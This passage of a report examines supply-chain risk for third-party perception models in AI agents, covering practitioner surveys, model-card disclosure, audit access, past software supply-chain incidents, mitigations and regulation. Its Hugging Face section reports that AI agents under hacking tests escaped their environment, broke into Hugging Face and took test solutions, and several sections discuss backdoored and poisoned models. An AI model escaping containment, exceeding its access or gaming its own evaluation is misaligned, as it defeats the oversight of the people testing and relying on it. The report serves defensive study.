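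Lee has seen incidents that companies don't publish, but he gave no numbers, and his customers may not be typical. He also has a commercial interest because his firm sells security products, and he recommends isolating developers' systems before buying tools that monitor AI.

According to IT-Online, the security company Kaspersky similarly describes attacks on software packages, such as the LiteLLM compromise, as events of 2026, but lists malicious changes to open models among its predictions for 2027. Neither Lee nor Kaspersky names a confirmed case of someone attacking a deployed perception model through its supplier.

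The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because they would be hard to recognise. A malicious software package usually has to run code or send stolen data somewhere, and investigators can look for both. A backdoored captioner could make a shopping agent buy the wrong blanket without doing either. The customer would probably blame an ordinary mistake, and if the developer had not kept the photograph, nobody could run it through the captioner again. Lee warns that the discovery of one campaign could quickly move the threat from demonstrations to real incidents. For now, developers have good reason to expect attacks through software packages more often than through altered weights, but they have no reliable estimate of how often attacks through altered weights occur.

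## Surveys of what developers check and what suppliers disclose

Several research teams have surveyed developers, who may know of attacks that never became public. Few respondents had seen an attack on a model, and few felt prepared for one. The answers are a poor guide to how common attacks are, because people who answer such surveys differ from people who don't.

### What practitioners report

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning*, speaking to the developer in charge of machine learning and the person responsible for security at each. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they didn't have the right tools to secure their models. Only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said attacks on models looked "futuristic" and was more worried about phishing and malware.

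The team also asked which attack would harm each organisation most. Ten chose poisoned training data, four chose backdoored models, and none chose an attack on the machine learning supply chain. The zero is only weak evidence that they didn't care about suppliers, because each organisation could pick only one attack and the list offered backdoored models as a separate option, illustrated by the same paper as the supply-chain option. The published choices add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations.

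The sample contained no startups, and 22 of the 28 organisations worked in security-sensitive fields such as banking and healthcare. Organisations in other fields were probably no better prepared.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, and 24 (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems, but only five described an attack on machine learning. Three of the five involved misleading inputs, and in two of those, both about self-driving vehicles, the respondents doubted that anyone had acted on purpose. Another case came closest to an attack through a supplier, because a partner company's employees feared automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data.

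The team recruited unpaid participants through personal contacts, social media and direct messages in online communities. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they knew too little, had never encountered the problem or thought it irrelevant to their work. Counting those nine as having seen no attack would lower the share only from 3.6% to 3.4%, but many others may have ignored the invitation for the same reasons. The count may also miss victims, since a developer whose captioner has a well-hidden backdoor would truthfully report no attack.

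*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a second survey, which 271 unpaid practitioners answered at least in part between April and July 2023. Almost half (48.1%) fine-tuned models from third parties, and 24.3% used no third-party models. The paper also compares working systems with the assumptions in attack research. In most of the papers it reviewed on query-based attacks, the attack needed at least 100 queries, and in many it needed between 100 and 1,000. Only 4.8% of participants allowed between 100 and 1,000 queries, while about 16% allowed fewer than 100 and about as many set no limit.

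Only 4.1% of participants gave outsiders the access needed to craft a white-box adversarial example. This figure probably understates the exposure of perception models, because it covers only access to the finished model. If the shopping agent's developer fine-tunes a public captioner and keeps the result private, the model would count as closed in the survey, but an attacker could still use the public original to prepare adversarial photographs. The researchers also excluded people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT, which would rule out many developers who build agents entirely from hosted models.

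The more recent *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) adds little. It reports a survey of 12 professionals, whom the team recruited through posters at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a post on a message board for their university's alumni. Of the 24 people who responded by email, the team chose 12 who qualified and paid them $5 each.

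They report that people with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. However, they ran six tests on 12 people. Correcting for six tests lowers the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008, and only the result for a background in privacy meets it. None of the four surveys was aimed at people who build agents.

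### How developers choose a model to download

For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) contacted 100 Hugging Face users, 50 with paid accounts and 50 with free ones, and interviewed the 12 who responded. (The paper gives a response rate of 24%, but 12 out of 100 is 12%.) The team had picked the users who had published the most models, so the interviewees probably knew the site better than most developers.

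The interviewees described similar processes. They decided whether an existing model would suit the task, chose a type of network, picked a few published models, fine-tuned and compared them, and deployed the best. Almost all used popularity as a guide. One said a model with "lots of downloads" was a good place to start, and others trusted large companies such as Google and Meta.

Comparing models on the developer's own task can show that a captioner is bad at describing blankets, but it would not expose a backdoored encoder like BadVision's. A model's popularity is also weak evidence that it has no backdoor, because 1,000 developers who run the same accuracy test will all miss the same trigger.

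Ten of the 12 interviewees complained that model pages left out details, and nine had found differences between a model's claimed and actual performance. Only three raised security or privacy risks.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how widely suppliers used Hugging Face's protections in August 2022. Of 63,182 model repositories, 132 (0.21%) contained cryptographically signed changes, which help to show who made them. Of 6,243 organisations, 199 (3.19%) had verified their identity. The site's malware scanner flagged no models, but such a scanner checks for malicious programs and can't detect a backdoor planted in the weights.

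These counts are four years old, and suppliers may use the protections more now. But *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) reports that a participant at an industry meeting in September 2024 said nobody had worked out how to verify that a downloaded model is genuine and unaltered.

### What model pages disclose

A supplier can describe a model's training, uses and limits in a model card, a document on the model's page. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67% of models on Hugging Face had one, with a median length of about 238 words.

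Other studies looked for particular information. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted machine-readable tags on 1.9 million models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automatic tool to produce a bill of materials for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) inspected model cards by hand, and *Learning From the Best* (2026) searched 18 popular model cards for keywords.

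| Information | Study | Share of models that give it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, as a tag | *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* | 29.6% |
| Training datasets, as a tag | *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* | 7.1% |
| Training datasets, in the bill of materials | Erfan and colleagues | 39.4% |
| Any information about training data, in the card | *Model Hubs and Beyond* | About 32% |
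| Limitations, in the bill of materials | Erfan and colleagues | 16.7% |
| Safety risks, in the bill of materials | Erfan and colleagues | 9.8% |
| Intended use, limitations, risks or misuse, in the card | *Learning From the Best* | 12 of 18 |

The two machine-readable counts of training datasets differ mainly because one includes every model on the site and the other only models that people download. The higher figure is therefore more relevant to an agent developer. A supplier that leaves the field empty may still disclose the information in the text of the card or in a linked paper. Some models need no base-model tag because their suppliers trained them from scratch. The result of 12 out of 18 comes from a small sample and is compatible with a true share between about 41% and 87%.

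*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found that more than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. Many mentioned limitations, bias or safety tests, but few described them in depth. If a card warns only that a captioner "may make mistakes", the shopping agent's developer won't learn from it that the captioner confuses maroon with red.

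Suppliers may have a commercial reason to write better model cards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none. Weekly downloads tended to rise afterwards. A dishonest supplier could exploit this by publishing an altered copy of an encoder with the original's card, so that developers would read an accurate description of a different model. All the counts in the table measure whether information is present, not whether it is true.

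Customers of closed models depend on what the company chooses to publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores major model companies out of 100 for transparency, and their average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Adding companies or tightening the criteria can also lower an average, so the drop doesn't show that any particular supplier disclosed less.

The companies tended to publish results of capability and risk tests, but were weaker on four things that a buyer of a perception model would need:

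- **Overlap between training and test data.** If a captioner trained on the test photographs, its published accuracy will be too high for photographs it has never seen.
- **Test methods.** IBM's own test of its face classifier gave a much lower error rate than the outside audit, apparently because IBM left out low-confidence answers.
- **Enough detail to repeat the test.** The developer can then rerun it after an update.
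- **Involvement of outside testers.** They have less reason to choose a flattering test.

The developer would also want to know which encoder the model contains and when the supplier last changed it. They can't learn such details about one captioner from a company's overall score.

### How much access an audit needs

Outsiders depend less on disclosure if they can examine the model themselves. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, which lets auditors query the specific system under audit and see how it would behave in practice. Querying works for any kind of model and avoids some of the risks of giving outsiders more access. The audits of face and speech services described earlier used this method.

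Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) put their conclusion in their title, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. The two positions are compatible, because a minimum need not be enough. For perception models, results from earlier sections support the case for greater access in four steps:

1. A rigorous audit should look for rare and hidden failures as well as ordinary mistakes.
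2. Queries alone can't rule out some of these failures. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for backdoors that respond only to a valid signature.
3. An auditor with the weights can search for such failures more effectively.
4. Weights don't come with a history. To find out who supplied the training data, or whether somebody fine-tuned the model before release, the auditor also needs the supplier's records.

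The third step is the most open to dispute. White-box access strengthens a search but does not make it conclusive, since the scanner DECREE still missed BadVision's backdoor. Black-box access was enough to find Whisper's invented sentences. A developer worried about accents can therefore learn a lot by testing the model through an ordinary account, but one who suspects the supplier of planting a backdoor needs far more access.

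Suppliers have reasons to withhold details of their models. Google's policy on reporting flaws describes a model's architecture and weights as sensitive intellectual property. Leaked weights would also give attackers white-box access.

Supervised access could partly address both concerns. Kumar and colleagues point to the "transparency centers" where Kaspersky and Huawei let visitors inspect source code in a secure facility. They suggest using similar centres to examine machine learning platforms, hosted services and models built into devices. Testing by a trusted third party, as in NIST's face recognition tests, keeps the supplier's secrets and the test set confidential, but the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

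### Permission to test and a place to report

People who test a commercial service without the supplier's agreement risk legal trouble and may have nobody to report a flaw to. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the reporting policies of 264 AI companies, taken from product lists by the market research firm Gartner. They found no public reporting channel at 96 companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that supply models, 8% lacked a channel and about half mentioned AI.

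A safe-harbour clause promises researchers some protection from legal action if they follow the company's rules. These clauses appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others, or roughly 54 of the 264 companies overall. Rules for testing can also be vague. One policy bans any action that could harm the company's language models, so a tester cannot tell whether using thousands of doctored photographs would count.

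The policies also differ in which flaws they accept.

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Supply-chain flaws | 4 | 1 |
| Hallucination (invented content) | 1 | 6 |

Only five policies mention adversarial examples, and most of those accept reports of them. Explicit refusals are more common for reports of invented sentences in a transcript. Amazon says it refuses such reports because the problems have no clear effect on an application's security.

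That reasoning is less convincing when an agent acts on the output. Under one policy, a flaw qualifies only if the model's output changes something in a victim's account or data, as happens when a shopping agent places an order. A developer who shows that a doctored photograph caused a purchase may have a stronger claim than a researcher who shows only that it produced a wrong caption.

Suppliers don't always fix the flaws reported to them. *Bad Characters* described attacks that used invisible characters against commercial text services. According to Piao and colleagues, the researchers received little response from suppliers, most of whom did not fix the problem at the time. Piao and colleagues also cite calls for a standard reporting format, legal protection for researchers, and relays that would pass reports along the supply chain. Relays would be especially useful for shared encoders,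 because a researcher who finds a flaw in a public CLIP encoder can tell its publisher but has no practical way to find every developer whose captioner or grounding model uses that encoder.

### Who developers think is responsible

Ten of the 28 organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed used machine learning as a hosted service. One respondent said they expected the provider to supply robust algorithms and platforms. Many security analysts likewise assumed that software such as TensorFlow and PyTorch was already secure against attacks on models, because large companies had released it. Microsoft, which conducted the interviews, sells such services, and a few interviews can't show how common this view is.

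Suppliers can also pass responsibility to the agent's developer, as OpenAI did when it advised against using Whisper to make decisions. But of the two, only the developer can test the finished agent on doctored photographs or recordings before customers use it.

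## How other software supply chains have handled dependency risk

Developers of ordinary software have depended on other people's work for much longer than agent developers have. A typical program contains dozens or hundreds of libraries that its developer neither wrote nor read. Some of those libraries have failed badly enough that companies, standards bodies and governments changed what they ask of suppliers and buyers. Most of these changes address one kind of failure and do little about the others.

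### How dependencies have failed

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to record events such as failed logins. Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation maintain it. In December 2021 they disclosed a flaw that became known as Log4Shell. When a program logged text in a certain form, the library fetched code from an address in the text and ran it. An attacker only had to enter the text somewhere a program would log it, such as a username field. The flaw was unintentional and came from a feature added in 2013.

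Apache soon published a fix, but many companies didn't know whether they used Log4j. Google's engineers initially counted more than 35,000 affected Java packages. Over 80% of these used Log4j indirectly, through another package and often through several more. The US Cyber Safety Review Board (2022), a government panel that investigated the case, reported that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours on its response. The panel expected vulnerable copies to stay in use for a decade or longer, although it found less exploitation than many experts had predicted.

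SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to monitor their networks. Intruders, whom the US government later linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into the system that built Orion from its source code. They swapped one source file for a malicious version while each build was running, so SolarWinds' developers saw nothing unusual in the code they worked on. In the spring of 2020, SolarWinds signed the finished updates and sent them out, and up to 18,000 customers installed one. The intruders then broke into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The security company FireEye discovered the compromise in December while investigating a breach of its own network.

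XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches in 2021 and gradually took over much of the work from an overstretched volunteer. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that affected remote logins on some systems. The backdoor accepted commands only from the holder of a particular private key, much like the signature-based backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues describe for classifiers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor five weeks later because logins on his test machine took about half a second longer than usual. The major Linux distributions had not yet included the compromised version in their stable releases.

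A faulty update, not an attack, caused the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024. The company's Falcon software watches Windows computers for signs of intrusion and regularly receives small data files describing new threats. One of these files made Falcon look for a 21st input value when the program supplied only 20, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had already failed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

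Each of these cases corresponds to one of the four sources of trouble for perception models. Log4Shell was an unintended weakness, XZ Utils contained a backdoor, attackers tampered with SolarWinds software before delivery, and CrowdStrike shipped a silent update.

### Attacks through package registries

More recent attacks have used package registries, the public sites where developers download libraries. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main registry for JavaScript. It stole login credentials from developers who installed an infected package and used them to publish infected versions of those developers' own packages. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said more than 500 packages were compromised.

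A related attack, Mini Shai-Hulud, began on 11 May 2026 in the packages of TanStack, a popular web framework. It reached more than 400 npm libraries within hours, according to Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff*. CyberInsider's *OpenAI confirms exposure in recent Shai-Hulud supply chain attack* (2026) lists Mistral AI among the victims. Mistral also publishes open-weight models, but the malware was in software packages, not model weights. The attack also affected two OpenAI employees' devices and exposed some internal credentials. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no evidence that anyone altered the company's software. OpenAI still replaced the certificates that identify its Mac applications as genuine and asked users to update by 12 June.

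The March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM involved software more closely related to AI agents. LiteLLM is a gateway that receives a developer's requests in one format and forwards each to the right AI model. A shopping agent that rents its captioner from one company and its language model from another might reach both through LiteLLM. Attackers obtained a publishing credential, apparently through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's team ran on its own code, and used it to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages.

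LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes malware that collected passwords, cloud keys and other credentials. The update does not mention any changes to the models' answers, but a gateway would be a convenient place to make them because every caption and transcript passes through it. An attacker could alter a caption there and mislead the shopping agent without tampering with its captioner.

The malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes according to LiteLLM, but for 2 hours and 32 minutes according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), which also reports more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure fits the download count better. Over 40 minutes, that many downloads would be almost 3,000 a minute, well above the average of about 1,700 for all versions of LiteLLM. Over 152 minutes, it would be about 780 a minute, or 46% of that average.

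PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations weren't pinned to a version and took the newest one. The estimate depends on how many downloads there were that day. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* cites 3.4 million downloads in a single day, which would put the share at about a third, still a large share of users for an attacker to reach in one morning.

### Whether anyone altered a model on Hugging Face

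Hugging Face distributes many of the perception models discussed so far, so an intruder who controlled the site could alter models that many agents use. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged this in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

No evidence has emerged that the agents altered a hosted model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports no sign of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and says that checks found the company's own software packages clean. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the only customer material the agents accessed was a set of solutions to hacking challenges, stored in five datasets. Those solutions would have helped the agents pass their test, and they had little reason to think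 that altering a captioner would help too.

But the intrusion reached further than five datasets. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach summarises a longer reconstruction that Hugging Face published on 27 July. The agents got into an internal database, production systems and some source-code repositories, and gained write as well as read access. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change that had reached users, but Dubach points out that this doesn't mean nobody could have made one.

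The evidence comes mainly from the company that was breached, and an outsider can't check every model on the site. A developer who recorded a captioner's checksum before July can check that model by downloading it again and comparing checksums.

### Matching measures to failures

The table lists the main technical responses, with a failure that each addresses and one that it would miss.

| Measure | A failure it addresses | A failure it misses |
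|---|---|---|
| Pinned version and hash | A malicious new release, as with LiteLLM | A flaw already in the pinned version, as with Log4j |
| Software bill of materials (SBOM) and public vulnerability identifiers | A known flaw in a buried component, as with Log4j | A flaw that nobody has reported |
| Signing | A file that somebody replaced after the supplier signed it | A malicious file that the supplier signed, as with SolarWinds |
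| Build provenance | A release made outside the supplier's normal process, as with LiteLLM | A malicious maintainer who uses the normal process |
| Reproducible builds | Tampering during the build, as with SolarWinds | Malicious source code |
| Staged rollout | An update that fails visibly, as with CrowdStrike | Malware that waits before acting |

Developers can pin a dependency by naming the exact version to install. A lock file gives stronger protection by also recording a hash of each file, a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same value. The installer stops if a download doesn't match its recorded hash. A version number alone protects less because registries have let suppliers add files to old releases. In July, Seth Larson of PyPI said the registry now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old (quoted in Willison, 2026). PyPI knew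 of no attacker who had exploited this.

The LiteLLM attack shows roughly how much pinning helps. People who ran the project's official container image (a ready-made package of the program and everything it needs) were unaffected because the image used pinned dependencies. FutureSearch found that 88% of the packages that depend directly on LiteLLM would have accepted a malicious version during the attack. A developer with an existing lock file was safe even when using one of these packages. But a library author's lock file doesn't protect users, because anyone who newly installs the library gets whatever dependency versions its published requirements allow.

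Pinning also keeps old flaws in place. Sonatype, which runs the main registry for Java packages and sells security tools, reported in 2024 that 13% of Log4j downloads were still vulnerable versions, nearly three years after the fix. A developer who pins therefore has to watch for flaws and decide when to move to a new version.

**Waiting before an update.** PyPI recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore anything published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have stopped both malicious versions of LiteLLM and a similar attack on the telephone services package Telnyx, which PyPI blocked after 3 hours and 42 minutes. It would not have stopped the XZ backdoor, which Freund found after five weeks, or the SolarWinds updates, which went unnoticed for months. A cooldown also delays repairs, so some update tools exempt security fixes.

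If everyone waits before installing new releases, somebody still has to notice the malware. PyPI works with researchers who scan new packages, so detection doesn't depend entirely on victims. According to Trend Micro, people noticed the LiteLLM malware because a bug in it started an endless series of processes and crashed a machine. The XZ backdoor was also discovered because it slowed a computer down. More careful attackers might have stayed hidden for longer than any practical cooldown.

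A public identifier lets everyone refer to the same flaw, as CVE-2021-44228 does for Log4Shell. A company that has software bills of materials (SBOMs) for its programs can search them for every version the identifier covers, instead of emailing each supplier. The same method works for known malicious packages, such as the two LiteLLM versions identified as PYSEC-2026-2.

In practice, both software bills of materials (SBOMs) and vulnerability databases have gaps. For *An Empirical Study on Software Bill of Materials*, Xia and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 practitioners and surveyed 65. They found that most third-party components came without an SBOM and that tools for using SBOMs lagged behind tools for producing them. Vulnerability identifiers also have to be matched to the affected software versions. The US National Vulnerability Database adds much of that information, but in February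 2024 it began to fall far behind.

Even when a project has a software bill of materials (SBOM), the list may be wrong. In *On the Correctness of Metadata-Based SBOM Generation* (2024), Yu, Song and colleagues ran four popular SBOM generators on 7,876 open-source projects. All four left out dependencies, and they often produced different lists for the same project. The team also showed that someone could hide a component by writing a project's files in a way that the generators parse incorrectly. The gaps that Erfan and colleagues measured in bills of materials for AI models are therefore partly a problem in ordinary software too. One of the four generators was Trivy, the scanner through which attackers later reached LiteLLM, so tools added for security are also dependencies that can carry risk.

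**Signing.** A supplier's digital signature on a release lets anyone check who signed the file and whether it has changed since, but not whether it is safe. LiteLLM's team began signing its container images after the attack. A signature check would have caught an Orion update replaced on a download server, but the signatures gave SolarWinds' customers false confidence because the company had signed the malicious updates itself.

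Signatures also help only if people can check them. PyPI dropped an older signing scheme in 2023 after an audit found that only about 36% of the keys used over three years could support a meaningful check. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) compared registries for Java, Python, container images and AI models. Suppliers signed far more often where the registry required it, and better tools improved the quality of signatures. News of attacks had little effect on how many suppliers signed. This suggests agent developers can't expect model suppliers to start signing just because a well-known model has been compromised.

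**Build provenance.** A provenance statement records which source code and which build system produced a file, and includes the file's hash. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that began at Google, defines three levels of assurance for builds:

1. The supplier publishes a provenance statement.
2. A hosted build service creates and signs the statement, so a developer at the supplier can't easily forge it.
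3. The build service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key out of their reach.

The LiteLLM attackers uploaded malicious versions directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal build process. If LiteLLM had been publishing a provenance statement with every release and users had been checking for it, its absence would have exposed those versions. LiteLLM has since adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, a system that replaces long-lived publishing credentials with short-lived ones and can attach provenance statements automatically.

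Provenance would have been less useful at SolarWinds because the intruders were inside the build system, so a provenance statement naming that system as the builder would have been accurate. Only the isolation required at level 3 might have kept them out. Provenance would not have exposed Jia Tan either if the backdoor had gone through the project's usual process, because Jia Tan was an authorised maintainer. Adoption has also been slow. *Analyzing Challenges in Deployment of the SLSA Framework for Software Supply Chain Security* (2024) examined 1,523 discussions in 233 software projects and identified complicated implementation and unclear communication as the two main obstacles.

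**Reproducible builds.** A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets the same file, bit for bit. If Orion's build had been reproducible, an independent group could have compiled it from SolarWinds' clean source code, compared hashes and seen that the official update was different. The group would not have needed to know that the malware existed.

Most open-source software can be rebuilt from source into an identical file. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, rebuilt 709,816 packages from old versions of the Nix software collection. Between 69% and 91% came out identical, depending on the year, and the share rose over time. About 15% of the failures occurred because the build wrote the current date into the file, which is harmless but changes the hash.

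Jia Tan hid part of the XZ backdoor in test files in the public source code and put the instructions that activated it only in the archive that Linux distributions download. Anyone who rebuilt the program from the archive would have reproduced the backdoor exactly, so a matching rebuild would not have exposed it. Comparing the archive with the public source code would have revealed the extra instructions, but a reviewer would still have had to recognise them as malicious. After LiteLLM was attacked, its team made this kind of comparison for each version from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 and found that the published packages matched the source code.

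In a staged rollout, a supplier sends an update to a small group first and continues only if nothing goes wrong. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the computers that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Some customers had chosen to stay one version behind, but that setting applied only to the Falcon program, not its data files. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing the data files in stages and letting customers choose when to install them.

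How well a staged rollout works depends on how common the fault is and whether anyone recognises it. The CrowdStrike file crashed nearly every Windows machine that loaded it, so releasing it to a handful of machines first would have exposed the fault. A fault that affects one machine in 10,000 has only a 63% chance of appearing in a first group of 10,000, and somebody would still have to connect the failure with the update. The SolarWinds malware stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, so a supplier that watched the first group for a day would have seen nothing.

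### Parts that the buyer cannot inspect

All these measures work best when someone can read the source code. Makers of medical devices, cars and bank software often use parts whose code they can't see, and the rules in those industries focus on what the buyer must do around the part.

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, calls such a part "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. The term covers general-purpose software that nobody developed for a medical device, and older software without adequate records of its development. A manufacturer may use it, but takes on duties that depend on how badly a failure could hurt someone. For software that could cause serious injury, the manufacturer has to:

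- record the part's name, supplier and exact version;
- specify what the device needs the part to do, and what the part itself needs in order to run;
- review the supplier's published list of known faults for any that could cause harm;
- treat a failure of the part as a possible cause of injury, and add protection where the risk calls for it;
- follow the supplier's updates and notice when support ends.

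If an infusion pump runs on a general-purpose operating system that its manufacturer cannot inspect, the manufacturer can add a separate circuit that stops the pump when the dose is too high. An operating system failure then can't by itself cause an overdose, so the manufacturer doesn't have to prove that the system never fails. Reviewing the operating system's known faults is weaker protection because it depends on what the supplier publishes. Since 2023, manufacturers of new medical devices that can connect to the internet have also had to give the US Food and Drug Administration a software bill of materials (SBOM) that includes purchased components.

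Carmakers work under ISO 26262, which covers failures of electrical and electronic systems. A supplier may develop a component without knowing which car it will go into, and the standard calls such a component a "safety element out of context". The supplier has to write down its assumptions about how the car will use the component, and the carmaker has to check each one against the actual car. If an assumption is wrong, somebody has to change the component or the car, or show that the difference is harmless.

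A camera supplier might, for example, assume that its speed-limit readings only appear on the dashboard. Connecting them to the cruise control would break that assumption, so a carmaker would have to deal with the added risk before selling the car. The method depends on the supplier thinking of the right assumptions. It also deals mainly with malfunctions, whereas a camera that misreads a sign with tape on it may be working as designed. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers that kind of hazard.

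ISO 26262 also lets a carmaker rely on a component's past record, which it calls a "proven in use" argument. If a component has run for *T* hours without a dangerous incident, then at a confidence level *c* its incident rate is at most

−ln(1 − *c*) / *T*

This is a version of the rule of three. The standard requires 70% confidence and, for the most safety-critical functions, a rate below one incident in a billion hours. The component therefore needs about 1.2 billion hours without an incident, equivalent to a million cars each driven for an hour a day for more than three years. Those hours count only if the component and its use have stayed essentially the same, so a supplier that keeps changing a component would struggle to accumulate enough of them.

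The closest parallel to a third-party perception model is a statistical model that a bank buys from a seller who keeps its workings secret. From 2011, US supervisors' main guidance on model risk was a letter known as SR 11-7. Under it, supervisors expected banks to validate their own use of a purchased model and to have a plan in case the seller stopped supporting it. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced the letter with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

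Under the new guidance, a bank remains responsible for managing a model's risks even if the seller keeps its code, data or methods secret. Good practice includes learning what the bank can about the model's design, development data and performance, and having its own staff or an outside party validate the model. The bank should then keep comparing the model's outputs with actual outcomes, which requires no access to the model's workings. For example, a bank that buys a model to predict loan defaults can count the defaults that occur, and a shop could similarly count the blankets that customers return because the colour is wrong.

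The guidance also recommends assessing risk across all of a bank's models together, because several may rely on the same data, methods or assumptions, as when two purchased models share a component. Few of the other rules deal with this directly.

These recommendations have little legal force. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. If a bank builds an agent, the guidance could cover a classifier inside it but not the language model that acts on the classifier's output. The guidance's only recommendation for the excluded systems is that banks use their general risk management to determine suitable controls.

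### Duties under European and US rules

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes some of these practices compulsory for most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Under the text adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. This duty also covers products already on the market. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

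From that date a manufacturer must exercise "due diligence" when it builds in components from others, including free open-source ones. The Act's introductory text suggests several ways to do this:

- check whether the component already carries the EU's conformity mark;
- check whether it receives regular security updates;
- look it up in public databases of known flaws;
- run additional security tests.

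Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must tell whoever maintains it, deal with the flaw in its own product and share any fix it has developed. The maximum fine for breaking the Act's main requirements is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act also requires manufacturers to produce an SBOM that covers at least the top level of dependencies. They don't have to publish it, but they must show it to the authorities on request. An SBOM with only the top level would have missed Log4j in most of the packages Google counted, because the library was further down. To prepare for a vulnerability like Log4Shell, manufacturers will have to list deeper dependencies too.

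The Act covers downloaded components more clearly than rented services. If the maker of a voice-controlled device downloads a speech recogniser and builds it in, the recogniser is a component and the due-diligence duty applies. It is less clear whether the duty applies to a recogniser rented from another company, even though the supplier can change it at any time. The Act treats processing on a remote server as part of a product only if the manufacturer developed the remote software or is responsible for its development.

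After the SolarWinds attack, the White House Office of Management and Budget required US federal agencies to collect a standard form from their software suppliers. In it, a company declared that it followed certain secure development practices, such as protecting its build systems and, as far as feasible, keeping provenance records for third-party components. The form gave the agency someone to hold responsible, but the agency had only the company's word and no independent evidence about the software.

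OMB withdrew its secure software attestation requirement on 23 January 2026. According to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026), OMB argued that the old rules had kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and had ignored insecure hardware. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) notes that the administration had already dropped a plan to write the attestation form into federal purchasing rules.

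*Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), a memorandum from OMB's director, makes each agency head responsible for the security of the software on the agency's network. Agencies may keep using the secure software development attestation form. They may also write contracts that require suppliers to provide an up-to-date software bill of materials (SBOM) on request, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. A supplier may therefore have to answer different questions from different agencies, and an agency that asks for nothing will learn only what the supplier chooses to disclose.

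## Which of those measures work for perception models

A downloaded captioner is a set of files, so the shopping agent's developer can pin its version, check its hash and list it as a component, as with any Java library. But nobody can tell from reading the weights how the captioner will describe a given photograph, so measures that depend on reading, rebuilding or patching code are much less useful for a trained model. Measures that limit the damage from wrong output work as well for a captioner as for other software.

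### Signing

In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced version 1.0 of a model-signing tool they built through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. The signature covers a list of hashes, one for each file in the model, so a developer who checks it checks the weights, settings and supporting files together.

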